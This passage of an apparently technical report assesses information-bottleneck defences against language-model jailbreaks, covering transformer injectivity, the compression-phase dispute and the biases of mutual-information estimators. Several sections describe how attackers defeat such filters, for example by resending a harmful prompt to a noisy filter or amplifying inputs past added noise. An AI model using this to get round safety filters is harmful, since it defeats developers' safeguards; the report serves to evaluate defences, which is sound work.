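Coarser rounding hasn't produced collisions in tests either. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of several models in 8 or 4 bits, and the smallest distances between final representations grew. Rounding the weights leaves the activations at higher precision, so rounding the activations is the more relevant test. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions on large sets of prompts with 8-bit activations in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models.

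### The information in a sampled reply

The mutual information between a prompt and the sampled reply R doesn't have this problem. It changes with the weights, and it can't exceed the entropy H(R), which is finite because replies have a maximum length.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity proof to the model's output distribution under the same assumptions, so the exact probabilities behind a reply, as distinct from the reply itself, also identify the prompt. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Language Model Inversion* that next-token probabilities are often enough to recover a hidden prompt in practice.

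The representation can hold all the information about the prompt even when the reply reveals almost none of it. For example, suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the model helps with probability 0.50 after one and 0.51 after the other. The exact probability identifies the prompt, so it carries one bit of information about it. A single reply of "help" or "refuse" carries only 0.00007 bits.

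An assessor should therefore check which variable a claim is about. The prompt's mutual information with the reply passes this check, and so does its mutual information with IBProtector's filtered version of the prompt, because the filter deletes tokens. Its mutual information with the activations of an ordinary transformer fails the check.

### What this does to the bottleneck objective

The usual training methods can't minimise the information bottleneck objective directly in a deterministic network. Amjad and Geiger point out that, for discrete inputs, the objective changes only when two inputs merge into one representation or separate again. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, so gradient descent can't reduce it. If a reported loss falls smoothly during training, it must be a surrogate for this objective.

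The objective also doesn't measure robustness, because mutual information doesn't change under one-to-one relabelling. Amjad and Geiger illustrate this with inputs that have two features. In class 0, the first feature lies between 0 and 1/2 and the second is close to 0. In class 1, the first is close to 0 and the second lies between 1/2 and 1. One network adds the two features, and another uses only the second. The objective has the same value for both. But the sum is about 1/2 for some inputs in both classes, so a tiny change can move an input across the first network's boundary, and attackers look for such changes. The second network can put its boundary at 1/4, well away from both classes.

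Amjad and Geiger conclude that the good results of bottleneck training must come at least partly from the changes researchers made to get it working, such as added noise and a different cost function. For example, the variational loss that Alemi and colleagues used is sensitive to relabelling, unlike mutual information, and it pulls representations into compact clusters. This may well help against attacks, but the benefit would then come from the geometry of the representations, not from a low I(X;Z).

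Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, found further problems when the target Y is a function of X. Defences are often in this situation, because each training prompt usually comes with one wanted response or one label, such as "answer" or "refuse". With β attached to the compression term, the aim is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β · I(X;Z)

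Z can't hold more information about Y than about X, and it can't hold more than H(Y). For any β between 0 and 1, the objective is therefore at most (1 − β) · H(Y). A representation that copies Y reaches this maximum for every such β, so changing β doesn't control the amount of compression. On the MNIST digits, Kolchinsky and colleagues found only three solutions as they varied β: no compression, one cluster per digit, and a single cluster for everything. When they squared the compression term I(X;Z), they also found the intermediate solutions.

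Their next caveat is more worrying for a defence. A representation that copies Y with some probability and is blank otherwise is also optimal for the amount of information it carries. Suppose that half of all prompts deserve a refusal, so H(Y) is 1 bit, and that a filter passes on the correct verdict 90% of the time and a blank 10% of the time. The filter carries 0.9 bits about the prompt and 0.9 bits about the verdict, and no other filter with 0.9 bits about the prompt can carry more about the verdict. But if the model answers whenever the filter passes on a blank, an attacker who sends the same harmful prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, even though the filter is optimal.

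Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that the layers of a classifier that makes no errors can't trade prediction for compression, contrary to what Tishby's later work had suggested. Every layer must keep all the information about Y, H(Y), so the layers can differ only in what else they keep. All three caveats hold approximately when Y is almost a function of X. Making I(X;Z) finite doesn't remove them, because they are separate from the problem of infinite information.

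### Noise, and how scaling defeats it

The most common fix is to add random noise to the activations. Z then no longer identifies X exactly, and I(X;Z) has a finite value that depends on the weights. But the noise has to be there when people use the model. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) requires this of its noisy networks. By contrast, *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2023) describes noisy networks as proxies for analysing real ones. That may be fine for studying how training works, but an attacker faces the real network, which doesn't have the added noise.

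A one-neuron example shows how much this matters. Let X be Gaussian with variance 1, and let Z = aX + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then

I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + a² / 0.01)

| Scale a | Information in Z, in bits | Factor that restores X in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 100 |

If the noise is part of the network, the network does lose information. At a = 0.1, the next layer can multiply its input by 10, but this also multiplies the noise, which is then as large as the signal.

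If the noise exists only in the measurement, the next layer receives aX without noise. Multiplying by 10 restores X exactly, so the network computes the same function as before, harmful outputs included, even though the measured information has fallen by 85%. Training can easily produce this result by shrinking one set of weights and enlarging the next. Many transformer layers even start with a normalisation step that removes the scale by itself.

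Amjad and Geiger warn about this kind of scaling and recommend adapting the noise to the representation. If the noise is always 10% of the standard deviation of aX, the result is 3.33 bits at every scale. Rescaling then can't change the result, but a network could still encode information in differences that are too small for the measurement to detect but that the next layer can use.

An attacker can't remove noise that the deployed network adds after reading the prompt. However, the number of bits still describes ordinary inputs, which carry half a bit at a = 0.1. An attacker who can push X to +10 or −10 produces a Z close to +1 or −1, and with noise of 0.1 the next layer can almost always tell which. This lets the attacker send a full bit, or more by using more than two values of X. To prevent this, the network has to limit the size of the signal for every input.

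Very weak noise may not hide anything. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its representations at all positions in one layer. Each representation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one matches, then moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. They prove that it still recovers the exact prompt if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the representations of the two closest candidates.

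### Rounded activations and random encoders

Rounding the activations in the running network also makes the information finite. If Z consists of d numbers with b bits each, it can carry at most b · d bits. This limit holds for all prompts and all weights, so no attacker can exceed it. But a single representation of 4,096 numbers at 8 bits each still has room for 32,768 bits, or about 1,900 arbitrary tokens. A useful limit needs a far smaller code and, as Safe Transformer showed, no path that lets information bypass that code. Rounding also makes the objective flat again, so training needs a surrogate. If researchers round the activations only to calculate the information, the limit doesn't apply to the model, and scaling can still make the result misleading.

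A stochastic encoder, such as the variational bottleneck or IBProtector's random mask, learns where to add randomness. The mutual information between the input and the random draw is a property of the running system as long as the draw stays random. Replacing the draw with its mean makes answers repeatable, but it also makes the encoder deterministic, so the information bound no longer applies.

The variational encoder also chooses the mean and spread of its code after seeing the prompt, and training controls only the average. For one coordinate with mean μ and spread s, the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian is

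½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats

The divergence is zero at μ = 0 and s = 1. If the encoder outputs μ = 10 and s = 0.1 for an unusual prompt, the divergence is 51.8 nats, or about 75 bits. A low average over the training prompts doesn't rule this out, but a developer can do so by building limits on μ and s into the encoder. For example, with s fixed at 1 and μ between −1 and 1, the divergence is at most about 0.72 bits per coordinate for any prompt, including an attacker's.

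### Information that a limited decoder can use

The last repair keeps the network deterministic and changes the definition of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain information about the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to everyone else.

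Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and ask how well the best one can do. H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average of −log f(y|z) that any predictor f in V achieves when it sees Z. H_V(Y) is the lowest average without Z. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, the quantity can be small even when Z completely determines Y, and it is much easier to estimate than mutual information. When V is simple enough and its log-probabilities are bounded, Xu and colleagues give a bound on the error of an estimate from samples, which typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

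In exchange, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so further processing can increase usable information. Let Z be two independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier can't get a lower average log loss than guessing, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer also computes the product of the two bits, a linear classifier can predict Y perfectly and the usable information rises to one bit. Finding no usable information about a harmful topic at one layer therefore doesn't limit how much is usable at later layers.

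The gap between stored and usable information also appears in language models. By the injectivity theorem, the last-token representation identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from it. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained a decoder to do this, and it recovered fragments of the wording and the general meaning. A better decoder may recover more, so this result is a lower limit on the information available.

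An attacker isn't bound by the family of decoders that the developers chose. Xu and colleagues tested this on three fairness datasets, where the aim was to keep anyone from recovering a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from the representation. Training hid the attribute well from the type of neural network used as the opponent, but other types could usually extract more. In a jailbreak, the relevant decoder is the rest of the language model, which is much more powerful than a linear classifier. A test of usable information should therefore use a family at least as capable as those remaining layers and include prompts written to defeat the defence.

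## Checking whether a measured fall in information is real: the compression-phase dispute

A paper on a defence may include a graph in which a layer's information about the input falls during training. In a deterministic network the true value is infinite or constant, so the graph must reflect something else. Researchers have argued since 2017 about what that is. They were studying small classifiers to learn why neural networks generalise to inputs outside their training data, but their experiments also show how easily a measurement method can produce a falling curve.

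### The 2017 experiment

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) studies a small network trained on a toy task. The network assigns one of two labels to a string of 12 bits, so there are 4,096 possible inputs. Its layers narrow from 12 neurons to 2, and each hidden neuron applies tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1.

They binned the activations to get a finite value for the mutual information. They divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals, replaced each activation with its interval, and calculated the mutual information from the result. They did this for 50 networks with different random starting weights.

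The curves had two phases. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. In the compression phase, over the rest of the 10,000 epochs, they lost information about the input, although no term in the loss function rewarded this.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each update from a random batch of examples. Once the network makes few errors, the updates are mostly noise and the weights wander at random. They argued that this wandering erases information that the label doesn't depend on, and they believed compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". If this held for neural networks in general, ordinary training would already remove some of the information that a compression defence is meant to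 remove.

However, when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed information about the label. They mention that the weights grew significantly during training, which turned out to be important.

### How equal bins turn growing weights into compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, rejected three claims: that deep networks in general go through the two phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the randomness of training causes compression.

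"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" first reproduced the 2017 curves with the original code. It then replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, and used 100 equal bins between the smallest and largest activations during training. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Two other estimators also found compression in tanh layers but not in ReLU layers. Compression was modest with softsign, which flattens out at both ends like tanh but more gently, and absent with softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU.

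They explain the difference with a model of a single neuron. The input X is Gaussian with variance 1, and the neuron computes h = tanh(wX), where w is its weight. The measured information is the entropy of the bin that h lands in.

When w is small, all the activations are near zero and occupy only a few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When w is very large, the neuron saturates. Almost every activation is then close to −1 or 1 and lands in one of the two outermost bins, so the measured information falls towards 1 bit.

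Saxe and colleagues also tried bins of equal width in wX, the neuron's value before it applies tanh. After tanh, these bins are very narrow near −1 and 1, so they still separate activations that the equal bins lump together. The table gives the measured information for this neuron with 30 equal bins in h, and with bins in wX that are each 0.1 wide:

| Weight w | Equal bins in h, in bits | Equal bins in wX, in bits |
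|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 4.88 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 8.69 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 12.01 |

When the weight grows from 1 to 10, the first method's estimate falls by 2.8 bits and the second's rises by 3.3 bits. The true information is infinite in every row.

In the full tanh network, switching to the second kind of bin removed the compression from most layers. When Saxe and colleagues measured information at the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits (log₂ 4,096) throughout training. Only the last and smallest layers of the tanh network lost information, near the very end of training, when activations came so close to −1 or 1 that different values rounded to the same number. That loss is real, because the running network can't recover those differences either.

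To test the role of randomness, they calculated each update from the whole training set, which removes the randomness from the updates. The tanh networks still compressed about as much. In ReLU networks, the updates also went from mostly signal to mostly noise during training, but no compression followed. The theoretical argument also has a gap. Random wandering makes the final weights differ unpredictably between training runs, but the mutual information concerns uncertainty about the input to a single network with fixed weights.

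Compression wasn't reliably linked to generalisation either. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting, and some linear networks generalised well without compressing.

In one of their experiments, they gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. The network's information about the noise inputs grew at first and then fell, while its total information about the input showed no compression. A network can therefore discard irrelevant information without any fall in the total. The total can also fall while the network keeps the information that an attacker uses. If a defence is supposed to remove adversarial suffixes, its developers should measure the information about the suffixes.

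### Clustering as the alternative reading

Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the binned measurement on the 2017 network with smaller and smaller bins. The curves flattened and approached ln 4,096 = 8.3 nats, or 12 bits, at every epoch. The falls in the original curves therefore depended on the bin width. But they were very consistent across 50 networks, so something in the networks must have been changing.

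To find out what, they added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use, so that the true information could change. A network for the MNIST digits made about 50 errors both without noise and with small amounts of it (standard deviation up to 0.1).

On the toy task, with a noise level of 0.005, the information really did rise and fall. In the fifth layer, it rose until about epoch 28 as the representations of different inputs moved apart, then fell from about epoch 80 as representations of inputs with the same label clustered. This layer has three neurons, so its activations fit inside a cube, and training pushed the two classes into opposite corners.

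A smaller example shows how much depends on the noise level. Goldfeld and colleagues trained one tanh neuron on four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which the first three belong to one class. Suppose the noise is weak enough that all four can be told apart at some point in training. The neuron then carries 2 bits about its input. Once training has merged the first three, the only thing left to learn from the neuron is whether the input was 3, and this is worth

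¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) = 0.81 bits

The curve falls from 2 bits to 0.81. With much stronger noise, the first three inputs are never distinguishable from one another, so the curve starts near zero and rises to at most 0.81 bits as the two classes separate. A graph of this clustering can therefore go down or up, depending on the noise level.

The same clustering explains the binned curves of ordinary networks, which have no noise. As representations cluster, they occupy fewer bins, so the binned estimate of mutual information falls. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier experiments measured clustering rather than mutual information.

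Tanh is only one way to produce clusters. A linear version of the toy network lost information because it projected its inputs onto fewer dimensions, and a tiny network with leaky ReLU, which never flattens out, also compressed. Compression therefore doesn't require an activation function that flattens out at both ends.

Clustering was also unnecessary for good results. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, most neurons stopped saturating and the compression disappeared. The network with the penalty reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the network that compressed.

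Binning can also miss clusters. In the MNIST network, even two bins per neuron gave about 9.2 nats at every layer and epoch, the maximum for 10,000 images. Yet individual neurons did compress, and the distances between representations showed clusters. This happens because a layer of 128 neurons with two bins each has 2¹²⁸ possible patterns, so nearly every image gets its own. Layers in language models have thousands of neurons, so binning each neuron separately would most likely give a constant estimate, however training changes the representations.

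### The case for the original result

In the online review forum for Saxe and colleagues' 2018 paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that its authors "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). Saxe and colleagues tried further estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. Another team later tested a new estimator on the disputed ReLU network and saw both phases.

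The complaint about estimation had some merit. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activation in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If the bins have to cover the largest value overall, nearly all the activations in a layer with much smaller values fall into the lowest bin, and the measurement can't show what happens in that layer.

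They therefore set the bins separately for each layer and epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. As a second method, they added noise in proportion to the layer's largest activation. The two methods gave similar results:

- Some ReLU networks compressed and others didn't, although they differed only in their random starting weights. Averaged over 50 networks, the curves were almost flat.
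- Networks with ELU, Swish or centred softplus, none of which flatten out at both ends, compressed on average.
- L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, made ReLU networks compress strongly and prevented overfitting.
- Compression in the output layer correlated with accuracy. Compression in the hidden layers didn't.

These results count against the claim that ReLU networks don't compress, but they give little support to the theory that compression explains generalisation. The edges of adaptive bins also move between epochs, so a change in the curve can come from the bins as well as from the network. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't derive their methods rigorously.

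Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to estimate mutual information by training networks whose activations can take only 256 values (8 bits). The networks used these rounded values during and after training, so the researchers could calculate the mutual information exactly for a given dataset, without adding bins for the measurement.

The output layer went through a compression phase in every experiment. On the toy task, the last hidden layer of the tanh network also compressed, while the information in its earlier layers stayed almost constant. The hidden layers of the ReLU network didn't compress. On MNIST, a ReLU network with a two-neuron bottleneck showed small compression phases, but the information in more expressive networks stayed at its maximum.

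The 2017 result was therefore not purely an artifact. But when Lorenzen and colleagues applied 30 equal bins to an ordinary tanh network, they saw both phases in every layer, which suggests that the coarse bins exaggerated the effect in the earlier layers. Another of their experiments supports this. Networks with 4-bit activations gave curves much like the binned ones but fitted the data worse, so they needed the details lost at that precision.

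Their aim had been to settle the controversy, and they say that they couldn't, because the outcome depends on the network. The earlier studies they list are evenly divided: six saw a compression phase, six didn't, and nine had mixed results. One of the six that didn't is by a founder of the theory. The thesis of Shwartz-Ziv (2022), *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, includes this study, written with Alex Alemi, of infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks. (The 2017 paper spells the name Schwartz-Ziv.)

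### Larger networks and language models

Mutual information is harder to measure in larger networks because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Butakov and colleagues therefore reduced the number of dimensions before measuring it in a convolutional network for MNIST with random noise after each layer. An autoencoder, a network trained to summarise its input and rebuild it, reduced each image from 784 pixels to 4 numbers. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, reduced each layer's output to 4 numbers. They then estimated the mutual information between the image summaries and each layer's summaries.

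They found no clear large-scale compression phase. There may be several shorter phases, and their number seems to vary between layers. The first coincided with a faster drop in the loss, whereas in the 2017 account compression starts once the error is already small.

Butakov and colleagues themselves prove that the summaries can lose any amount of information, even when the reduction is the best possible by squared error. Suppose a layer has two independent coordinates. One has a variance of 100 and is pure noise, and the other has a variance of 1 and encodes whether the request is harmful. If we keep only the direction of greatest variance, we keep only the noise, so the measured information about harmfulness is zero even though the next layer still receives both coordinates.

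Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, took the idea to language models. They followed the OLMo2 models through pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and measured the representations of 10,000 text samples as follows:

1. Scale each representation to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Choose 100 random directions as reference points.
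3. Assign each representation partly to every reference point, with more weight on the closer ones. A temperature setting controls how sharply the weights favour the closest points.
4. Average these weights over all representations to get a distribution over the 100 points, and calculate its entropy.
5. Do the same for only those representations that share an input token, and subtract the average result from the overall entropy.

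In the OLMo2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about the input first rose and then slowly fell. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but didn't compress meaningfully afterwards. In the Pythia family, the smaller of two models compressed, while the larger was still gaining information late in training. Using 50 reference points instead of 100 changed the values for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model but not the overall pattern. Using other text collections didn't change the pattern either.

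Here, "input" means only the current token or the last two to four tokens, because whole prompts are too varied to count. When the input was three or four tokens, the models lost information about the text that follows as well as about the input.

The scale is also easy to misread. A value of 1 corresponds to log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, and the highest value for the current token in any finished model was 0.15, or about 1 bit. One bit can distinguish between two equally likely tokens, while these models have vocabularies of tens of thousands. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the exact representation identifies the whole prompt, so 1 bit can't be the amount of information available to the rest of the model. Conklin and colleagues say that their quantity is useful for comparing models, and they don't claim that it measures the true entropy.

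I think the clustering explanation fits these curves well. The curves show how strongly the directions of the representations depend on recent tokens, at a resolution that the temperature sets. This may be useful to know, since the ratio of output information to input information correlated with benchmark performance across 47 open models (r = 0.52). But a falling curve of this kind doesn't mean that the model has lost access to any part of the prompt.

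### What is settled and what is open

The main facts about measurement are no longer in serious doubt. In a deterministic network, a measured fall in information depends on the bins or noise the researchers chose, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that it can track clustering. Small tanh networks show a fall when measured with equal bins. Networks can generalise well without compression in their hidden layers, and compression doesn't require random updates.

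It is still unclear how common compression is. Compression depends on the activation function, layer width, regularisation and the random starting weights, so a result for one network is weak evidence about another. Nobody has established whether clustering helps networks generalise, or under which conditions. The evidence on language models is newer and concerns ordinary pre-training, not training against jailbreaks.

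### What to ask about a falling curve

Suppose developers fine-tune a model with an information penalty and publish a graph showing I(X;Z) falling from 9 bits to 4 on 10,000 different test prompts. If the model is deterministic and gives each prompt its own representation, the true value is log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits both before and after fine-tuning. The estimate was 4.3 bits too low before fine-tuning began, so the graph reflects the resolution of the measurement as well as the model.

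The developers should first redraw the graph with other bins, halving the bin width several times and trying a different spacing, such as equal numbers of activations per bin. The fall will disappear in almost any deterministic model once the bins are fine enough, so the useful result is the width at which it disappears. A fall that appears only at one coarse setting is very weak evidence of clustering, but one that persists over a wide range of widths is decent evidence. If it persists at the precision at which the model runs, as in the 8-bit networks of Lorenzen and colleagues, the layer has lost the information, at least for the tested prompts.

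If the developers add noise only for the measurement, they should likewise scale it to each layer's activations and vary it by at least a factor of ten in each direction. A different noise level can turn a falling curve into a rising one, as the four-input example shows.

The choice of activation function matters because saturation alone can produce the whole measured fall in information. Changing the function in a large language model would mean retraining it, but the developers can repeat the experiment on small models with two or three different functions. For the large model, they can report how the sizes of the weights and activations changed during training. If the measured information falls at the same time as the activations cluster at the ends of their range or shrink towards zero, the binning is the likely cause.

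The graph should also show several training runs separately. Chelombiev and colleagues found rising, falling and flat curves among networks that differed only in their starting weights, and an average would have hidden this. If the paper shows several layers, each computed only from the one before, the assessor can also check the estimates against the data processing inequality. When Lorenzen and colleagues used 30 bins on a ReLU network, their estimates of information about the label violated the inequality, which showed that the estimation had failed.

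The most informative comparison is with a control run that uses the same model, data and number of training steps, but no information penalty. Ordinary training can produce a falling curve by itself, as it did in 2017. Only the difference between the two runs can be attributed to the penalty, and only if that difference remains when the bins and the noise are changed.

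## Checking the estimate and the bounds built on it

A developer who has shown that information really fell must also show how much remains. The number in a paper is usually an estimate, and most estimators err in one direction. An assessor needs to know which direction, because an overestimate of the remaining information can still support a safety claim, but an underestimate cannot.

### Which way each estimator errs

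"The filter passes at most 2 bits about the prompt" is an upper limit, so the evidence for it has to be an upper bound on I(X;Z). The most popular estimators give lower bounds. They train a critic, a neural network T that assigns a score to a pair (x, z). The critic sees real pairs, in which z came from x, and shuffled pairs, in which z came from a different prompt. The better it can tell them apart, the higher the estimate. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, explain how the main formulas are related (the logarithms are natural, so the results are in nats):

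- MINE: (average of T over real pairs) − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)
- NWJ: (average of T over real pairs) − (average of e^(T−1) over shuffled pairs)
- InfoNCE, for K real pairs at a time: average over i of log [ e^T(xᵢ,zᵢ) ÷ (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,zⱼ) ]

MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE cannot exceed I(X;Z) for any critic if their averages are taken over the whole distribution. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes that MINE's formula gives a tighter bound than NWJ's for the same critic. InfoNCE also cannot exceed log K, because the real pair's own score is one of the K terms in the denominator. With 32 pairs at a time, it cannot give more than 5 bits.

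A critic that has learned nothing gives every pair the same score, and all three formulas then return zero or less. An estimate near zero can therefore mean that the defence removed the information or that the critic failed to find it. Training the defence to lower such an estimate rewards it for either outcome.

The four-prompt toy model from the start of the report illustrates both a lower and an upper bound. The true mutual information between prompt and reply is 0.704 bits. If the critic can't distinguish the jailbreak from the plain phishing request, it can use only their combined rate of help, one quarter, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the reply. The other two prompts leave none. The best lower bound this critic can reach is therefore 0.954 − ½ × 0.811 = 0.549 bits. The missing 0.155 bits are the information that the adversarial suffix carries about the reply. Comparing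 the replies with a fair coin gave an upper bound of 0.75 bits.

The KL term that Alemi and colleagues minimised in their image classifier is an upper bound of the same kind, with any fixed distribution q in place of the coin:

I(X;Z) ≤ average over x of D( p(z|x) ‖ q(z) )

Developers can use it only if they know the probability p(z|x) of each code for a given prompt. They know this probability for a stochastic encoder, but not for a system they can only sample from.

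Poole and colleagues also give a pair of bounds that need no trained critic. For each prompt in a batch, the program divides p(zᵢ|xᵢ) by the average of p(zᵢ|xⱼ) over the batch and takes the logarithm. The expected result is a lower bound if the average includes the prompt itself and an upper bound if it leaves the prompt out. A paper on a stochastic defence can easily report both.

The same approach works for replies. A language model computes the exact probability p(r|x) of every reply it samples, and a second language model that never sees the prompt can supply q(r). The average of log p(r|x) − log q(r) is then an upper bound on I(X;R), apart from sampling error.

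### What a sample can prove

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on all lower bounds computed from samples, including those from estimators that nobody has invented yet. Take any procedure that turns N samples of (X, Y) into a number and that, for every possible distribution, stays at or below the true mutual information with at least 99% probability. For N of at least 50, this number is at most

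2 ln N + 5 nats

with at least 96% probability, no matter how large the true value is. A thousand samples can certify at most 27 bits, and a million at most 47.

For example, suppose a filter receives 1,000 prompts, all different, and passes each one unchanged. If the prompts are random strings of 20 tokens, as in the IBProtector example, the filter passes 299 bits. If they come instead from a list of 50 million such strings, all equally likely, it passes only log₂ 50,000,000 = 25.6 bits. A sample of 1,000 from this list contains no repeats about 99% of the time, so we usually can't tell from the sample which case is true. A procedure that must be right in both cases can't safely report more than 25.6 bits. To certify the full 299 bits, it would need about 10⁴⁴ samples.

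The original MINE paper claimed that a reasonable number of samples is enough. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misuse of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean when the values have a known range. The MINE paper used the range of the critic's score T, but the formula averages e^T, whose range is exponentially larger. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that a tight lower bound needs a sample size exponential in the mutual information.

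The theorem covers only procedures that assume nothing about the distribution. A developer who knows the encoder's formula can do better. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other, which can give realistic values when mutual information is large. But both entropy estimates are upper bounds, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

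A defence needs an upper bound, and samples alone can't provide a useful one either. Suppose each prompt consists of 1,000 random tokens, or 14,970 bits, and a filter passes one prompt in 10,000 in full and blocks the rest. On average the filter passes about 14,970 ÷ 10,000 = 1.5 bits. A test with 10,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of missing every prompt that gets through. In that case all the outputs are blank, and any sensible estimator will return zero. With longer prompts, the error is larger but no easier to detect.

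The KL term doesn't solve this by itself, because developers average it over a sample of prompts, which can miss the same rare ones. They also need a limit on how much a single prompt can contribute. The encoder described earlier has a built-in limit of 0.72 bits per coordinate, so with 100 coordinates no prompt contributes more than 72 bits. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is then at most 72 × √(ln 100 ÷ 20,000) = 1.1 bits above the average measured on 10,000 random prompts, with 99% confidence. The measured average plus 1.1 bits is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information at that confidence, but only for prompts from the tested distribution.

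### Why trained estimators break their own bounds

MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE are lower bounds when the averages are exact. On a finite sample, a trained critic can push all three above the true value. In the worst case, the critic memorises the real pairs in the training data and scores each of them 100 and every other pair zero. MINE then returns 100 nats on that data, even if X and Z are independent.

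MINE's estimate can also be too high, because the average of e^T over shuffled pairs can depend mostly on a few rare pairs with very high scores. A sample usually misses these pairs, which makes the term that MINE subtracts too small. Poole and colleagues therefore describe MINE's estimates from samples as neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information.

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, show that estimates computed on the training data can exceed the true mutual information. They generated pairs of variables that share exactly 4 bits, embedded them in vectors of 500 numbers with a random neural network, and trained critics on 256 or 16,384 pairs. On the training data, the estimates rose past 4 bits and kept rising. The curve showed no visible change at the true value, so stopping after a fixed number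 of epochs or when the loss levels off gives an arbitrary result. On held-out pairs, the estimates rose and then fell sharply.

When the true value was 8 bits, the standard estimators gave results that were too low or too high. InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, its ceiling for batches of 128 pairs, while SMILE overestimated dramatically as the sample grew. SMILE is a version of MINE that clips extreme scores to reduce noise, which Song and Ermon (2019) showed can be severe in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, where they proposed the method. They proved that even with the best possible critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true value in nats and n is the number of shuffled pairs. For 10 nats and 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation is at least 4.7 nats. Reducing it to 0.1 nats would take at least 2.2 million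 pairs.

Abdelaleem and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Train the critic and stop at the epoch where the estimate on held-out pairs peaks. Report the training estimate from that epoch.
2. Split the data into 2, 3 and up to 10 equal parts and repeat the estimate on each part.
3. If the estimates change roughly linearly with the number of parts, extrapolate to unlimited data and give an interval. If they don't, report that the estimation failed.
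4. Repeat with larger critics until the result stops rising.

On pairs of distorted handwritten digits that share only the digit, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, close to the true value of 3.3. This accuracy depends on the shared information having a simple structure. With 4 bits spread over 500 hidden dimensions, at 0.008 bits each, the estimate stayed far below 4 even with about 100,000 pairs. A defence that spreads information thinly across a representation could therefore score well without removing any of it.

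An assessor who wants a valid lower bound can ask the developers to freeze the trained critic and apply NWJ or InfoNCE to new pairs. Memorising the training pairs then no longer raises the estimate, and its expected value is at most I(X;Z). This estimate can disprove a safety claim. If the developers say that the filter passes at most 2 bits, but the estimate from a frozen critic is reliably 3, their claim is false.

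### Choosing and testing an estimator

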